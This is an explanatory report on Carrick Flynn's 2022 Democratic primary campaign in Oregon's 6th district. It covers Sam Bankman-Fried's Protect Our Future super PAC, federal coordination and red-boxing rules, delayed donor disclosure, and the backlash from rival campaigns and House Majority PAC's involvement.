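# Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress

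## The candidate, the donor and the super PAC

Carrick Flynn ran in 2022 for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's 6th congressional district, a newly created seat in the US House of Representatives. He was a lawyer and researcher who had worked on AI governance and pandemic prevention, and he had never run for office. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that got most of its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $11.4 million supporting him. Flynn came second in the primary on 17 May with 18.4% of the vote. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

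Some observers think Flynn lost because he was wrong for the district, some think the money itself put voters off, and others think the donors made a reasonable bet and lost. All three explanations depend partly on what a rich donor could legally do for a candidate and how well the people involved knew each other.

### What the law allowed

Federal law distinguishes between giving money to a candidate and spending money in support of one. In 2022, a person could give a candidate's campaign up to $2,900 per election in direct contributions, according to *Contribution Limits for 2021–2022* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The primary and the general election count separately, so one supporter could give a candidate $5,800 in all.

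Independent expenditures have no spending limit. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines them as ads that openly urge people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate and that the payer does not make in cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party. If the payer and the campaign plan an ad together, the FEC's *Coordinated communications* explains that it legally counts as a contribution to the campaign, so the contribution limits apply. A million dollars of coordinated television would be more than 300 times the $2,900 limit.

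The FEC decides whether an ad is coordinated by looking at who paid for it, what it contains and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. An outside group's ad that says "vote for Flynn" meets the payment and content tests, so whether it is coordinated depends on those dealings. The ad is coordinated if the campaign asked for it, took a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing, or told the payer in a substantial discussion what the campaign planned or needed. It is also coordinated if a shared contractor or a recent former employee passed that kind of information to the payer, but not merely because the payer and the campaign know each other.

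Most of these standards exempt information that a payer takes from a public source, and the FEC lists a candidate's website as one. Campaigns use this exemption by "red-boxing." They post suggested messages on their sites, often inside a red box, and friendly groups copy them into ads without any private contact.

Super PACs do most of this spending. They date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling and a related case, *SpeechNow*, made them possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, they may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give money to the candidates. They must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden if it comes through another organisation.

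Protect Our Future was technically a hybrid PAC, a committee that runs a super PAC account alongside a separate account for limited contributions to candidates. The FEC's *Bank accounts of nonconnected PACs* requires such a committee to keep the money in the two accounts separate and to charge each account its share of the overheads. In practice the group operated as a super PAC. It had given nothing directly to any candidate by late July 2022, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022).

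### An open seat

Oregon gained its sixth House seat after the 2020 census. The district runs from Portland's southwestern suburbs past Salem and west to the Coast Range. It had no incumbent and leaned Democratic. According to The Hill's *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest* (2022), it would have backed Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 55% to 42%. The winner of the Democratic primary would be the favourite in the general election, although some national Democrats worried that the party could lose the seat.

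Michigan Public (2022) counted nine candidates in that primary, five men and four women. Oregon holds no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes wins, and in a field of nine that could take well under half the vote. This gave a newcomer with a large advertising budget a plausible route to the nomination, but it also helped any rival with solid local support.

Governor Kate Brown endorsed Andrea Salinas, a three-term state representative, as did Suzanne Bonamici, whose existing House district overlapped with the new one, the Service Employees International Union and the Planned Parenthood Action Fund. The other candidates included Teresa Alonso Leon, also a state representative; Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner; Kathleen Harder, the chair of the state medical board; and Matt West, an engineer at Intel. Oregon seldom sends outsiders to Congress. The Hill noted that all five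 of the state's sitting House members had first served in the legislature or on a county commission, and that the last person elected straight from private life was David Wu, in 1998.

### Carrick Flynn

Flynn was 35 and came from Vernonia, a logging town northwest of Portland. His family was already relying on food banks when a flood destroyed their home in 1996. A scholarship from the Ford Family Foundation took him to the University of Oregon, and he then went to Yale Law School. He spent the five years after Yale moving between jobs in law and human rights, according to *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022), a report for the state's public broadcaster. His résumé listed nonprofit jobs in Kenya, Liberia, East Timor, India, Malaysia and Ethiopia.

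*The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (ASB, 2022) gives the fullest account of that period. It is an endorsement that Flynn's friend Andrew Snyder-Beattie posted under his initials. Snyder-Beattie had worked with Flynn at Oxford and by 2022 led grantmaking on pandemic preparedness at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He credited Flynn with removing an obstacle to a nationwide vaccination programme in India, potentially saving thousands of lives, and with securing a court decision that moved over $1 billion into health programmes. A reader, Habryka, objected that the post read like marketing and doubted the claim about lives. After the two went through background documents together, Snyder-Beattie reported that they both found the claim adequately supported.

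Flynn came to Oxford in 2015. He became an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a university research centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, and worked there on AI strategy and policy. The Hill reported that he also helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, while Snyder-Beattie wrote that Flynn "set up" the centre. Flynn later did research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and moved back to Oregon when the pandemic hit in 2020.

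VanderHart dates Flynn's study of pandemics to 2015, while Snyder-Beattie says he turned to the subject during COVID. By 2021 he was working on policy. He helped write a proposal that went into the Biden administration's $65 billion plan for preventing future pandemics, and worked with Open Philanthropy on a measure that appeared in an early draft of that year's infrastructure bill. Congress removed the measure and funded almost none of the wider plan. Flynn gave this as a main reason for running, and announced his candidacy on 1 February 2022.

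### Bankman-Fried and the turn to politics

Flynn's Oxford colleagues and his largest backer belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Some members "earn to give", taking high-paying jobs in order to donate the money. Many are also longtermists, who put great weight on the distant future and therefore on preventing anything that might cut it short, above all engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

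Bankman-Fried was the most famous person earning to give. He studied physics at MIT, traded at the firm Jane Street, founded the cryptocurrency trading company Alameda Research, and in 2019 started the exchange FTX. Estimates put his fortune at $21 billion by mid-2022. He explained his approach to giving in a long interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation that grew out of the movement. They recorded it in February, the month Flynn entered the race.

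Bankman-Fried compared options by expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by the chance of getting it. He started FTX even though he thought it had about a 20% chance of success, because the potential gain was so large. He applied the same reasoning to charity. A second fortune adds little to one person's life, but saving a second thousand lives is worth as much as saving the first, so a donor who cares only about the total should accept long odds that a prudent household would refuse.

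Rob Wiblin, interviewing Sam Bankman-Fried, pointed out that the US government spends roughly $20 trillion in a presidential term, while a presidential campaign costs about $1 billion. Bankman-Fried agreed with the logic and thought effective altruists could usefully spend something like a billion dollars on politics every two years. He admitted the estimates were rough, saying of politics that "we don't really know what we're talking about there in some ways", but found them compelling once people wrote them down. He also knew of studies in which the average campaign ad had no net effect, and inferred that some ads help and others hurt, so a careful spender could run only the helpful ones.

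Primaries appealed to him because, as he said on another podcast that spring, "the amounts spent in primaries are small", so a donor with an opinion could have an impact. Garrison, who had worked on a state legislative campaign, argued similarly in a comment on Snyder-Beattie's post that money matters more in more obscure races, and that House primaries are the most obscure federal elections.

Effective altruists also had a theory about what one member of Congress could achieve. Bankman-Fried said that he had given more to lobbying for pandemic preparedness than to anything else, and that nobody in Congress was really against it. The trouble was inertia. When negotiators needed to shrink a bill, they cut whatever no legislator would fight for. A single member who treated the issue as a priority might therefore protect billions of dollars, and Snyder-Beattie put numbers on the idea. Suppose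 electing Flynn raised the chance of eventually passing something like the $65 billion plan by only 1 in 500:

$65 billion × 1/500 = $130 million of pandemic spending in expectation.

He acknowledged that diminishing returns made this worth less than a guaranteed $130 million, though by no more than a factor of ten. He also acknowledged that a junior member would change little at first and that most of the benefit would come years later. The estimate is weak because the 1 in 500 figure is an illustrative guess, not based on the record of comparable legislators.

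The legal cap made this argument especially appealing to people of ordinary means. In most causes, a billionaire could cover whatever a small donor failed to give, but nobody could do that with a direct contribution to a campaign. Snyder-Beattie wrote that he was proud to have found a gift that large funders could not replace.

### Guarding Against Pandemics and Protect Our Future

Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe did the family's daily political work. He had been an aide to Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, and advised Democratic donors, including Sam. He ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that began in 2020, lobbied for preparedness and endorsed candidates. It was a dark-money organisation, meaning it could conceal its donors, but it openly named Sam as a major funder. Gabe told VanderHart the problem was that "everyone is supportive but few people champion it."

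Protect Our Future followed in January 2022. According to its website, its purpose was to "help elect candidates who will be champions for pandemic prevention". Its president, Michael Sadowsky, was a political strategist and data scientist who had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics. A spokesman, Mike Levine, told FactCheck.org that the committee considered Guarding Against Pandemics' endorsements and then spent money where it thought this would most improve its champions' chances. By the end of June it had raised $28 million, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The early filings had been less clear about the source of the money, and reporters had to work out that the first millions came from Bankman-Fried.

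Bankman-Fried said in the February interview that he was probably spending more than half his time on cryptocurrency regulation and visited Washington every couple of weeks, so Oregonians had some reason to wonder whether he wanted a friendly vote on the issue. Flynn told The Hill that he had never studied cryptocurrency and had no policy on it.

### Why pandemics and not AI

Flynn had spent years on AI governance, yet AI hardly featured in the race. *Carrick Flynn*, an entry in the EA Forum's online wiki, highlights fixing Congress, building a green economy and preventing pandemics as his campaign issues. VanderHart found pandemics listed on his website below technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. The super PAC's ads presented him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. KOIN, a Portland television station, did mention his past, introducing him as the founder of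 an organisation concerned with AI.

Flynn may have come closest to the subject when he discussed computer chips. Daniel Filan interviewed him for more than an hour about topics including pandemic preparedness and semiconductor manufacturing. In *Podcast interview with Carrick Flynn*, Filan admitted that during the campaign he had known little more about Flynn's policies than that Flynn was "against pandemics" and wanted to spend money to stop them. Filan was interested and came from the same movement, so most Oregon voters presumably knew less.

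Flynn does not seem to have explained publicly why he left AI out. One likely reason is that COVID had killed about a million Americans and he had a specific plan that Congress had just dropped. Another is that his backers favored spending on pandemic prevention. Bankman-Fried could list about $10 billion worth of useful projects against pandemics, from early detection to faster vaccines, but he described AI as "more of a thinking thing than a money thing" unless safety came to depend on buying huge amounts of computing power. Flynn speculated that the donors saw him as an obvious person to take up the pandemic issue.

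### Who knew whom

Reporters found several connections between Flynn and the Bankman-Frieds. Flynn's wife, Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn, worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation, in 2017 and 2018, when Sam was briefly its director of development. She worked in Britain and he worked in the United States, and Flynn said he had not known that they overlapped. Flynn's former boss, Snyder-Beattie, worked at Open Philanthropy, and Sam had hired the head of his own foundation from there. Sam's parents each gave Flynn's campaign the legal maximum. Sadowsky also gave to the campaign while he was president of the committee advertising on Flynn's behalf.

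Gabe was the closest link. In an interview with the Portland newspaper Willamette Week, *Carrick Flynn Says He’s No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), Flynn said he had known Gabe since at least 2019. Asked whether the two had discussed a run for Congress beforehand, he neither confirmed nor denied it, replying, "I talked to basically everyone before this started." Such a conversation would not in itself have been illegal, since the coordination rules concern the ads and the campaign's plans, not the decision to run.

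Flynn told the newspaper that he had "never been in contact with Sam [Bankman-Fried] at all", and he told VanderHart that he had not spoken to anyone else at the super PAC either. None of the documented connections contradicts this, because a person can give to a campaign without talking to the candidate. They do help explain how Bankman-Fried could have heard of a first-time candidate in Oregon without meeting him.

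## What the outside money bought

Protect Our Future bought its first advertising for Flynn on 22 February 2022, three weeks after he announced his candidacy, and made its last purchase in Oregon on 14 May, three days before the vote. Over that period it spent $10,452,690 supporting Flynn and $935,705 opposing Andrea Salinas, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, an itemised list compiled from FEC filings. The two sums made up 47% of the $24.2 million that the PAC spent on independent expenditures in 2022. It spent less than a fifth as much on any other candidate as on Flynn.

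### Twelve weeks of advertising

The table shows total itemised purchases in thousands of dollars. "Other" covers ad production, phone calls, yard signs and the cards that canvassers hand out on doorsteps. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Television | Digital | Radio | Mail | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Flynn, from 22 February | 541 | 816 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1,369 |
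| For Flynn, March | 1,905 | 895 | 289 | 252 | 84 | 3,424 |
| For Flynn, April | 2,071 | 973 | 85 | 432 | 222 | 3,784 |
| For Flynn, May | 1,324 | 0 | 85 | 187 | 278 | 1,875 |
| Against Salinas, 11–14 May | 515 | 246 | 15 | 100 | 59 | 936 |
| Total | 6,356 | 2,931 | 474 | 971 | 656 | 11,388 |

More than half of the money went to television and about a quarter to digital advertising. The PAC's first television purchase was so large and so early that Willamette Week's *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat* (2022) projected $3.5 million in television spending by primary day if the pace held. The PAC ended up spending $5.8 million on television for Flynn, plus the $515,000 against Salinas.

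Protect Our Future bought digital advertising about every four weeks, spending $815,976 on 22 February, the same amount on 22 March and $845,976 on 19 April. The April advertising could have run until the vote, which probably explains why the PAC bought no more digital advertising for Flynn in May. Mail began on 21 March, and the PAC made 16 payments for it over the next seven weeks. Its purchases peaked on 19 April, at $1.9 million.

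The PAC spent some of the money on work that a campaign usually organises itself. It paid about $112,000 for phone calls urging people to vote, $37,400 for yard signs and $10,350 for doorstep cards.

Flynn's committee raised $1,147,786 over the whole race, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*, about a ninth of what the PAC spent in his favour. Salinas had the strongest support among local institutions but had raised less than $600,000 by early April, Jaquiss reported in *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million*. Later that month, VanderHart found that no other congressional candidate that year had half as much outside money behind them as Flynn. By early May the PAC's total had reached $8.6 million, which Willamette Week's *The 6th District Food Chain* (2022) described as the largest single independent expenditure in any US House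 primary.

Television stations must publish documents on the political advertising they sell, and these give some idea of its volume. In the *Political Files* hosted by the FCC, the federal broadcasting regulator, the Portland station KGW has 87 documents for Protect Our Future and 37 for House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership in Congress that also advertised for Flynn.

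On 11 May the PAC started attacking Salinas. This was its first negative campaign in any race, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022). It initially reported spending about $813,000 on the attack, and by 14 May further mail and digital advertising had raised the total to $935,705. Over the same days it reported only one new purchase in Flynn's favour, $4,662 of phone calls, although the $1.3 million of television it had bought on 3 May was probably still on the air. Oregon votes by mail, so the attack came too late to sway people who had already returned their ballots.

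### What viewers heard about Flynn

The PAC's first ads, which carried the tagline "Progress. Not Politics", introduced Flynn as someone who had grown up poor, was ready to serve and would protect Medicare and Social Security, the federal health insurance and pension programmes for older Americans. OPB's *National Democrats choose favorite via PAC* (2022) reported that by April the PAC was running ads about his support for seniors and his commitment to public service. Jobs were the other regular theme.

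Going by these descriptions, pandemics featured very little in the ads, although the PAC existed to prevent them. Both the PAC and the campaign did raise the subject in statements to the press. Michael Sadowsky, the PAC's president, said it supported Flynn because of his "deep expertise" on long-term problems, "namely, preparing for and preventing pandemics". Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, told Willamette Week in March that he was running because Congress needed people with the expertise to stop another pandemic like COVID.

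Neither of them seems to have explained the difference, but the reason was probably that a short ad has to make an unknown person familiar and likeable, and Medicare is a safer subject for that than biosecurity. The PAC needed Flynn to win the nomination, whether or not Oregonians cared about pandemics. The drawback was that the ads didn't explain why a cryptocurrency billionaire was paying for ads about Medicare.

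The campaign probably influenced these themes as well, since the law left it a way to tell the PAC what it wanted.

### How a super PAC can help without making contact

To stay clear of the coordination rules, campaigns publish what they would otherwise have told a super PAC in private.

Flynn's website had a "media resources" link to his photographs and videos, as Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022) reported. Anyone could use them to make an ad for him. The site also told his life story, which Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) summarised, and a PAC could build a script from it.

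Campaigns usually put red boxes on pages with dull names such as "Media Center" that political professionals know to check and ordinary visitors tend to miss. The New York Times' *The Little Red Boxes Making a Mockery of Campaign Finance Laws* (2022), which covered primaries around the country, explained the code used in them. If voters need to "hear" something, the campaign wants radio ads. "See" means television, "read" means mail, and "see while on the go" usually means digital advertising.

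Many campaigns also specify the audience. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina candidate whom Protect Our Future also backed, specified Black voters aged 45 and over in Durham and white women of the same age in Orange County.

Super PACs monitor these pages and make ads from what they find, sometimes within days. On 29 April Kurt Schrader, a Democratic congressman from elsewhere in Oregon, posted three lines of attack on his challenger. On 3 May a super PAC began running television ads that did little more than rearrange those lines. Campaigns update their boxes as a race develops, so the exchange can continue until election day without the campaign and the super PAC speaking to each other.

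Flynn also had a red box, and The New York Times found that at least one of the many ads in his race echoed its language. This evidence is weaker than in Schrader's case, where the newspaper matched an attack point by point. But it suggests that the PAC was reading Flynn's page, and that some of what it told voters about him was what his campaign had asked for.

Red-boxing was common that year. In *Check the (Red) Box*, Gabriel Foy-Sutherland, a political scientist, and Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, used archived web pages to find 429 instances by 240 candidates in 130 House and Senate races. Regulators had done little to discourage it. The FEC had recently dismissed a complaint about an adviser to Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign who had asked on Twitter for particular television ads, which a super PAC then made.

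Adav Noti, the Campaign Legal Center's legal director, told the newspaper that the system was "a joke" and that coordination between candidates and super PACs had become the main way of corrupting federal campaigns. He has a point about the contribution limit, which is meant to keep candidates from owing too much to any one donor. A candidate who has more or less written a million-dollar ad owes the person who paid for it about as much as if the money had gone to the campaign.

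Red-boxing gives a campaign less control than it has over its own advertising. The campaign can ask for a message, but it cannot privately edit an ad, object to its tone or call it off. If Flynn's staff had discussed the attack on Salinas with the PAC in any detail before it aired, they would have risked turning $935,705 of advertising into an illegal contribution.

### The complaint about the footage

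On 1 March the campaign of Matt West, the Intel engineer running against Flynn, asked the FEC to investigate whether Flynn's campaign had given the PAC footage before making it public.

Protect Our Future sent its ads to television stations on 17 February, the same day Flynn's campaign uploaded a video containing some of the same material to its public YouTube channel. West's campaign manager, Robin Logsdon, argued that the PAC could hardly have found the video, edited an ad and delivered it within hours. If the footage had come from the campaign beforehand, Logsdon wrote, this was a "brazenly illegal coordinated effort".

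Flynn's campaign replied that the PAC could have taken the shots from an older, shorter video (58 seconds) that the campaign had posted on 4 February. This video was private when Willamette Week first published its story, so readers could not check the claim. The campaign then made it public again and sent the newspaper screenshots of YouTube's viewing statistics as evidence that it had been public in February. The video had 116 views, roughly as many as the campaign's more recent public videos. Balwit called the complaint frivolous and the allegation "entirely false". Sadowsky called it absurd and said that the PAC had made all its ads from publicly available content.

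The campaign's explanation is plausible. Thirteen days is plenty of time to turn a public video into an ad, and a private video would be unlikely to get as many views as the public ones. But the evidence came from the accused side, and an outsider could not tell from it exactly when the campaign changed the video's settings.

Under federal rules, a group that pays to republish a campaign's own material, even public footage, may be making a contribution to that campaign, whether or not the two have been in touch. The FEC's six commissioners have often disagreed about how to apply this. The FEC's *Attachment J-1* (2023), a list of 59 coordination cases that the agency supplied in answer to questions from Congress, includes several in which its lawyers recommended pursuing an outside group for republication. In the cases involving the veterans' group VoteVets and the Senate campaign Peters for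 Michigan, the commissioners split three to three and closed the files, because the commission needs four votes to proceed.

In one set of such cases, commissioners who had voted against enforcement defended their position in a written statement, noting that the FEC's own lawyers had found too little evidence to infer coordination and had not recommended action against the candidates.

No public ruling on West's complaint appears to exist. Given how the commissioners had voted on similar cases, a penalty was unlikely without evidence of direct contact, which nobody has publicly produced.

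### When voters could see the donors

Oregonians could follow the PAC's spending almost as it happened, because committees report large independent expenditures in separate notices within a day or two. The PAC filed its notice of the 22 February purchases on 24 February. Committees disclose their donors' names much later, in periodic reports.

According to ProPublica's index of the committee's filings, *Protect Our Future PAC*, the PAC registered on 18 January, filed its first donor report on 15 April, and amended that report on 19 and 20 April. The report covered the period through the end of March, by which time the PAC had raised $14.1 million and spent $8 million. A spokesperson for the PAC said that Bankman-Fried had given $13 million of the amount raised.

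Protect Our Future raised another $10.1 million in April, which it disclosed in its next report on 20 May, three days after the primary. On the day of the vote, its filings therefore covered only 58% of the money it had raised by the end of April.

This gap arose partly because Protect Our Future changed its reporting schedule. Flynn's campaign filed a pre-primary report on 5 May, with figures up to 27 April. Protect Our Future did not file one because it had switched from quarterly to monthly reporting after its April report, and committees that report monthly do not have to file before a primary. Whatever the reason for the switch, it meant that voters did not see the group's April figures before the primary.

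Despite the delay, readers of the local press knew early on who was paying for most of the ads, though not how much more money was coming. Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire’s Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* named Bankman-Fried as the PAC's funder in the first days of the advertising. But his $6 million gift to House Majority PAC became public only on 20 April, after that group had also begun supporting Flynn.

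### Justice Unites Us

Another group supporting Flynn concealed its funding more thoroughly. Justice Unites Us was a new super PAC that presented itself as a way to mobilise Asian American and Pacific Islander voters. Its backers described it as a multi-million-dollar national effort, and its co-chair Lindy Li, a member of the Democratic National Committee, argued that targeted investments like this could decide close races, according to NextShark's *Asian Democrats form multi-million-dollar super PAC*. The group planned to spend heavily in states with important Senate contests, such as Arizona and Georgia. By late May, however, its only independent expenditure was $846,000 to support Flynn, who is white, in a House primary in Oregon.

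Justice Unites Us PAC's money paid for field work and advertisements, according to InfluenceWatch's *Justice Unites Us PAC*. It was more than Salinas had raised at the time, and the press briefly confused it with Protect Our Future's spending. Jaquiss credited Protect Our Future with spending $5.8 million on Flynn by 6 April, including $847,000 on door-knockers. The itemised list of Protect Our Future's spending contains no such payment, and without it the total by that date is about $4.9 million, so Jaquiss's figure seems to have combined the two groups' spending.

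Local observers were puzzled. *Congress 6*, a commentary MacKenzie wrote before the group revealed its donor, noted that the district did not have an especially large Asian population. The group described itself online as a project of the Family Friendly Action Fund, a type of nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

Justice Unites Us did not have to name its donor until after the vote because of when it formed. It registered in late March, just before the first quarter ended, and began spending in April. It had to report its spending promptly, so the $846,000 was public more than a month before the vote. But it received the money too late to include in a first-quarter report, and its next report was not due until 20 May.

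That report named the wrong donor, Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy organisation in Washington. Willamette Week contacted Protect Our Care, which denied any knowledge of the donation, and then Justice Unites Us (*Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*, 2022). On 24 May, Justice Unites Us filed a corrected report with Protect Our Future as its only donor and called the original entry a "typo". The names are similar enough to make a clerical error believable. However, InfluenceWatch's profile of the group still lists Protect Our Care as its sole known donor, citing a May filing.

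Willamette Week concluded that by keeping donations out of view until after the primary, Bankman-Fried had avoided questions about how broad Flynn's support was. His motive is uncertain, and Protect Our Future may simply have wanted a partner that could run a field operation. But an Oregonian who looked up Flynn's supporters in early May would have found three apparently separate organisations, one of them devoted to Asian American voters, when Bankman-Fried had given money to all three, directly or through Protect Our Future.

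Justice Unites Us reported the $846,000 in its filings, separately from the $11.4 million that Protect Our Future reported spending itself. Together, the two amounts bring Protect Our Future's money in the race to about $12.2 million.

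## The reaction in Oregon and the result

Criticism of the money began the day Protect Our Future made its first purchase. "A tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas has no place in Oregon politics," Robin Logsdon, Matt West's campaign manager, told Willamette Week on 22 February. Logsdon also accused Bankman-Fried of trying to buy a seat for his friend. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, replied that Flynn had never met or talked to Bankman-Fried. Apart from West's complaint to the FEC, the rival campaigns mostly kept their anger private for the next seven weeks.

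### Questions about the candidate

On 12 April Willamette Week reported that Flynn's public voter file showed he had voted in only two of the 30 elections open to him since 2008, the general elections of 2008 and 2016. Balwit said that he had spent many years abroad and had just voted in a recall election in Yamhill County, where he lived. Jeanne Atkins, a Democrat who had run the state's elections as secretary of state, reviewed the file for the newspaper. She pointed out that Oregon mails ballots to voters living abroad well before an election, and concluded that until his candidacy Flynn "has not cared about either Oregon or national politics".

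Flynn gave a fuller explanation of his voting record in the East Oregonian's *Oregon congressional candidate has attracted $6M from national PACs* (2022). In 2012 he was living in East Timor and thought a ballot could not get there and back in time. In 2016 he voted from Britain. He missed the 2020 election while on a month-long road trip, moving from Washington to Oregon, and said of it, "I just messed up."

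Flynn also had few known donors in Oregon. Ten named Oregonians had together given his campaign $20,220, or 2.4% of the $830,000 it had raised by the end of March, according to Willamette Week's *Piecing Through Carrick Flynn's Few Oregon Contributions* (2022). One of the ten worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Campaigns don't have to name people who give $200 or less, so Flynn may also have had small donors in the state.

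On 4 May Willamette Week published a group of stories titled "Bitcoin Republic". In *How Oregon's New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022), a farmer reported that people in Yamhill County called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", and Chuck Bennett, the mayor of Salem, said that Flynn had never contacted him and, as far as he knew, had never been to the city. Flynn had been there, since the newspaper had printed campaign photographs of him in Salem in April. But he told the newspaper that he had knocked on fewer than 500 doors. Another resident suggested to Monahan (2022), in *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn*, that voters might have liked Flynn if they had known his story, but might now reject him because of his funding.

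Flynn had some local support. Frank Bubenik, the mayor of Tualatin, told the East Oregonian that Flynn listened well and had followed up on his requests when other candidates had not. Bubenik recorded a television ad for Flynn without having met him in person.

Willamette Week published much of the critical coverage. It had endorsed Salinas, and Flynn had skipped its endorsement interview, but its main findings came from public records and his campaign did not dispute them.

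### The spotted owl

Flynn's own remarks caused further trouble. He had criticised Oregon's land use rules for holding back development and blamed protections for the northern spotted owl for ruining the economy of Vernonia. Those protections restricted logging across the Northwest from the 1990s. They remain a bitter subject in timber towns, but environmentalists, who have influence in a Democratic primary, are proud of them.

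In mid-April Flynn discussed the owl on a local podcast, the Oregon Bridge. Several environmental groups then said in a joint statement that they were "stunned and deeply saddened" to hear him mock environmental protections. Critics also accused him of sympathizing with Timber Unity, a group that formed to fight climate legislation and that some Democrats regard as extremist.

Flynn's spokesman, Christian Sinderman, said in Michigan Public's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* (2022) that Flynn had misspoken, but Flynn told Willamette Week that he was "emphatically not a Timber Unity supporter", that he had never said otherwise, and that people should listen to the recording. He said he worried about what conservation had done to timber towns, as he did about Detroit's car workers, and wanted the government to cushion such changes. MacKenzie, who was writing for a conservative blog and had no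 reason to protect a Democrat, judged in *Will candidate Carrick Flynn's $8M do the trick?* that the remarks did not fit the critics' description, though he found the podcast hard to follow because Flynn talked so fast.

### House Majority PAC enters the primary

On 11 April the other campaigns learned that House Majority PAC had bought about $1 million of television advertising for Flynn. The group, which is close to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, exists to help Democrats beat Republicans and had very rarely taken sides between Democrats. Its first two ads aired the next day. In one, a childhood friend described Flynn's plans for clean energy jobs and the flood that destroyed his home. In the other, the owner of a boxing gym called him a fighter.

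Six of Flynn's eight opponents responded with a joint statement the same day: Salinas, Teresa Alonso Leon, Loretta Smith, Kathleen Harder, Matt West and Cody Reynolds, an army veteran and cryptocurrency investor. VanderHart's *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* (2022) reports that they condemned the PAC's "unprecedented and inappropriate decision" and asked it to let Oregon's voters choose. Salem Reporter's *House Democrats' PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6* quotes them calling the purchase "a slap in the face to every Democratic voter and volunteer in Oregon". They also pointed to the cryptocurrency industry's interest in Washington and asked what the source of the money wanted in exchange. Five of them repeated the criticism at a press conference in Salem on 12 April.

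Two of the signatories, Reynolds and West, had themselves made fortunes in cryptocurrency and were spending them on the race. Reynolds said he had put in $2.7 million of his own money, yet he told NPR that if Flynn won, "democracy is dead".

Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, wrote on Twitter that it was "flat-out wrong" for the PAC to weigh in when the party had several strong candidates. He had not endorsed anyone, so his criticism was harder to dismiss as self-interest.

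The PAC's spokesman, CJ Warnke, said it would do "whatever it takes" to keep the House Democratic and that backing Flynn was a step towards that. He did not explain why Flynn would be a stronger nominee than a three-term legislator. Balwit said Flynn was the only candidate who could carry the district solidly. Flynn said he had found out about the ads at the same time as his opponents.

### The charge of slighting candidates of colour

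The PAC had backed Flynn, a white man who had never held elected office, in a field that included three women of colour who were current or former elected officials. About a fifth of the district's residents were Latino, the highest share of any district in the state, and Oregon had never sent a Latino to Congress. Smith, who is Black, accused the House leadership of "trading favors" and taking Black voters for granted.

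The sharpest protest came from BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. It had recruited Salinas, helped her hire staff and endorsed her early. In a statement on 11 April, CHC BOLD PAC (2022) called her one of the most qualified Latinas running for Congress. Its chairman, Ruben Gallego, a congressman from Arizona, complained that House Majority PAC was spending against her when its job was to beat Republicans.

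This was partly an older grievance. House Majority PAC had announced more than $101 million of advertising for the 2022 elections, but only about $1.3 million of it was in Spanish (Rodriguez 2022, *'A slap in the face'*). The PAC could reply that it had spent $19 million on Hispanic candidates in six competitive races in 2018. But BOLD PAC usually gave House Majority PAC its leftover money after the primaries, between $1.25 million and $3 million each time, and BOLD PAC's leaders now saw House Majority PAC working against their candidate.

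BOLD PAC then bought advertising too. The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus throws $1 million into disputed Oregon primary* described the purchase, in late April, as a direct response to House Majority PAC. Gallego took no part in the decision because he ran the side of the group that worked with candidates' campaigns, which the law kept separate from the side that bought ads. ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*, which compiles FEC data, puts BOLD PAC's spending in the primary at $1,028,301. Press reports in May put it at $1.4 million to $1.5 million. BOLD PAC said only that it had spent "more than $1 million", which fits the lower figure. The spending was the group's largest investment in any candidate up to then.

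The money mattered more to Salinas than the same amount did to Flynn. Her first television ad ran on 12 April, seven weeks after his, and her own campaign had spent only a little over $500,000 by 27 April.

### What Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC

Rival campaigns suspected from the start that House Majority PAC had backed Flynn in return for Bankman-Fried's money. Logsdon said he did not know what the two sides had exchanged, but that anyone could speculate "that promises have been made". Outsiders could not check at the time because the PAC had not yet reported its April donors.

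The filings establish the following sequence:

| Date (2022) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Bankman-Fried gives House Majority PAC $6 million |
| 11 April | Rival campaigns learn of the PAC's ads for Flynn |
| 14–21 April | The PAC notifies the FEC of spending of $487,682, $2,995 and $448,800, a total of $939,477 |
| 20 April | The PAC files its report for March |
| 17 May | Primary |
| 20 May | The PAC files its report for April, which lists the gift |

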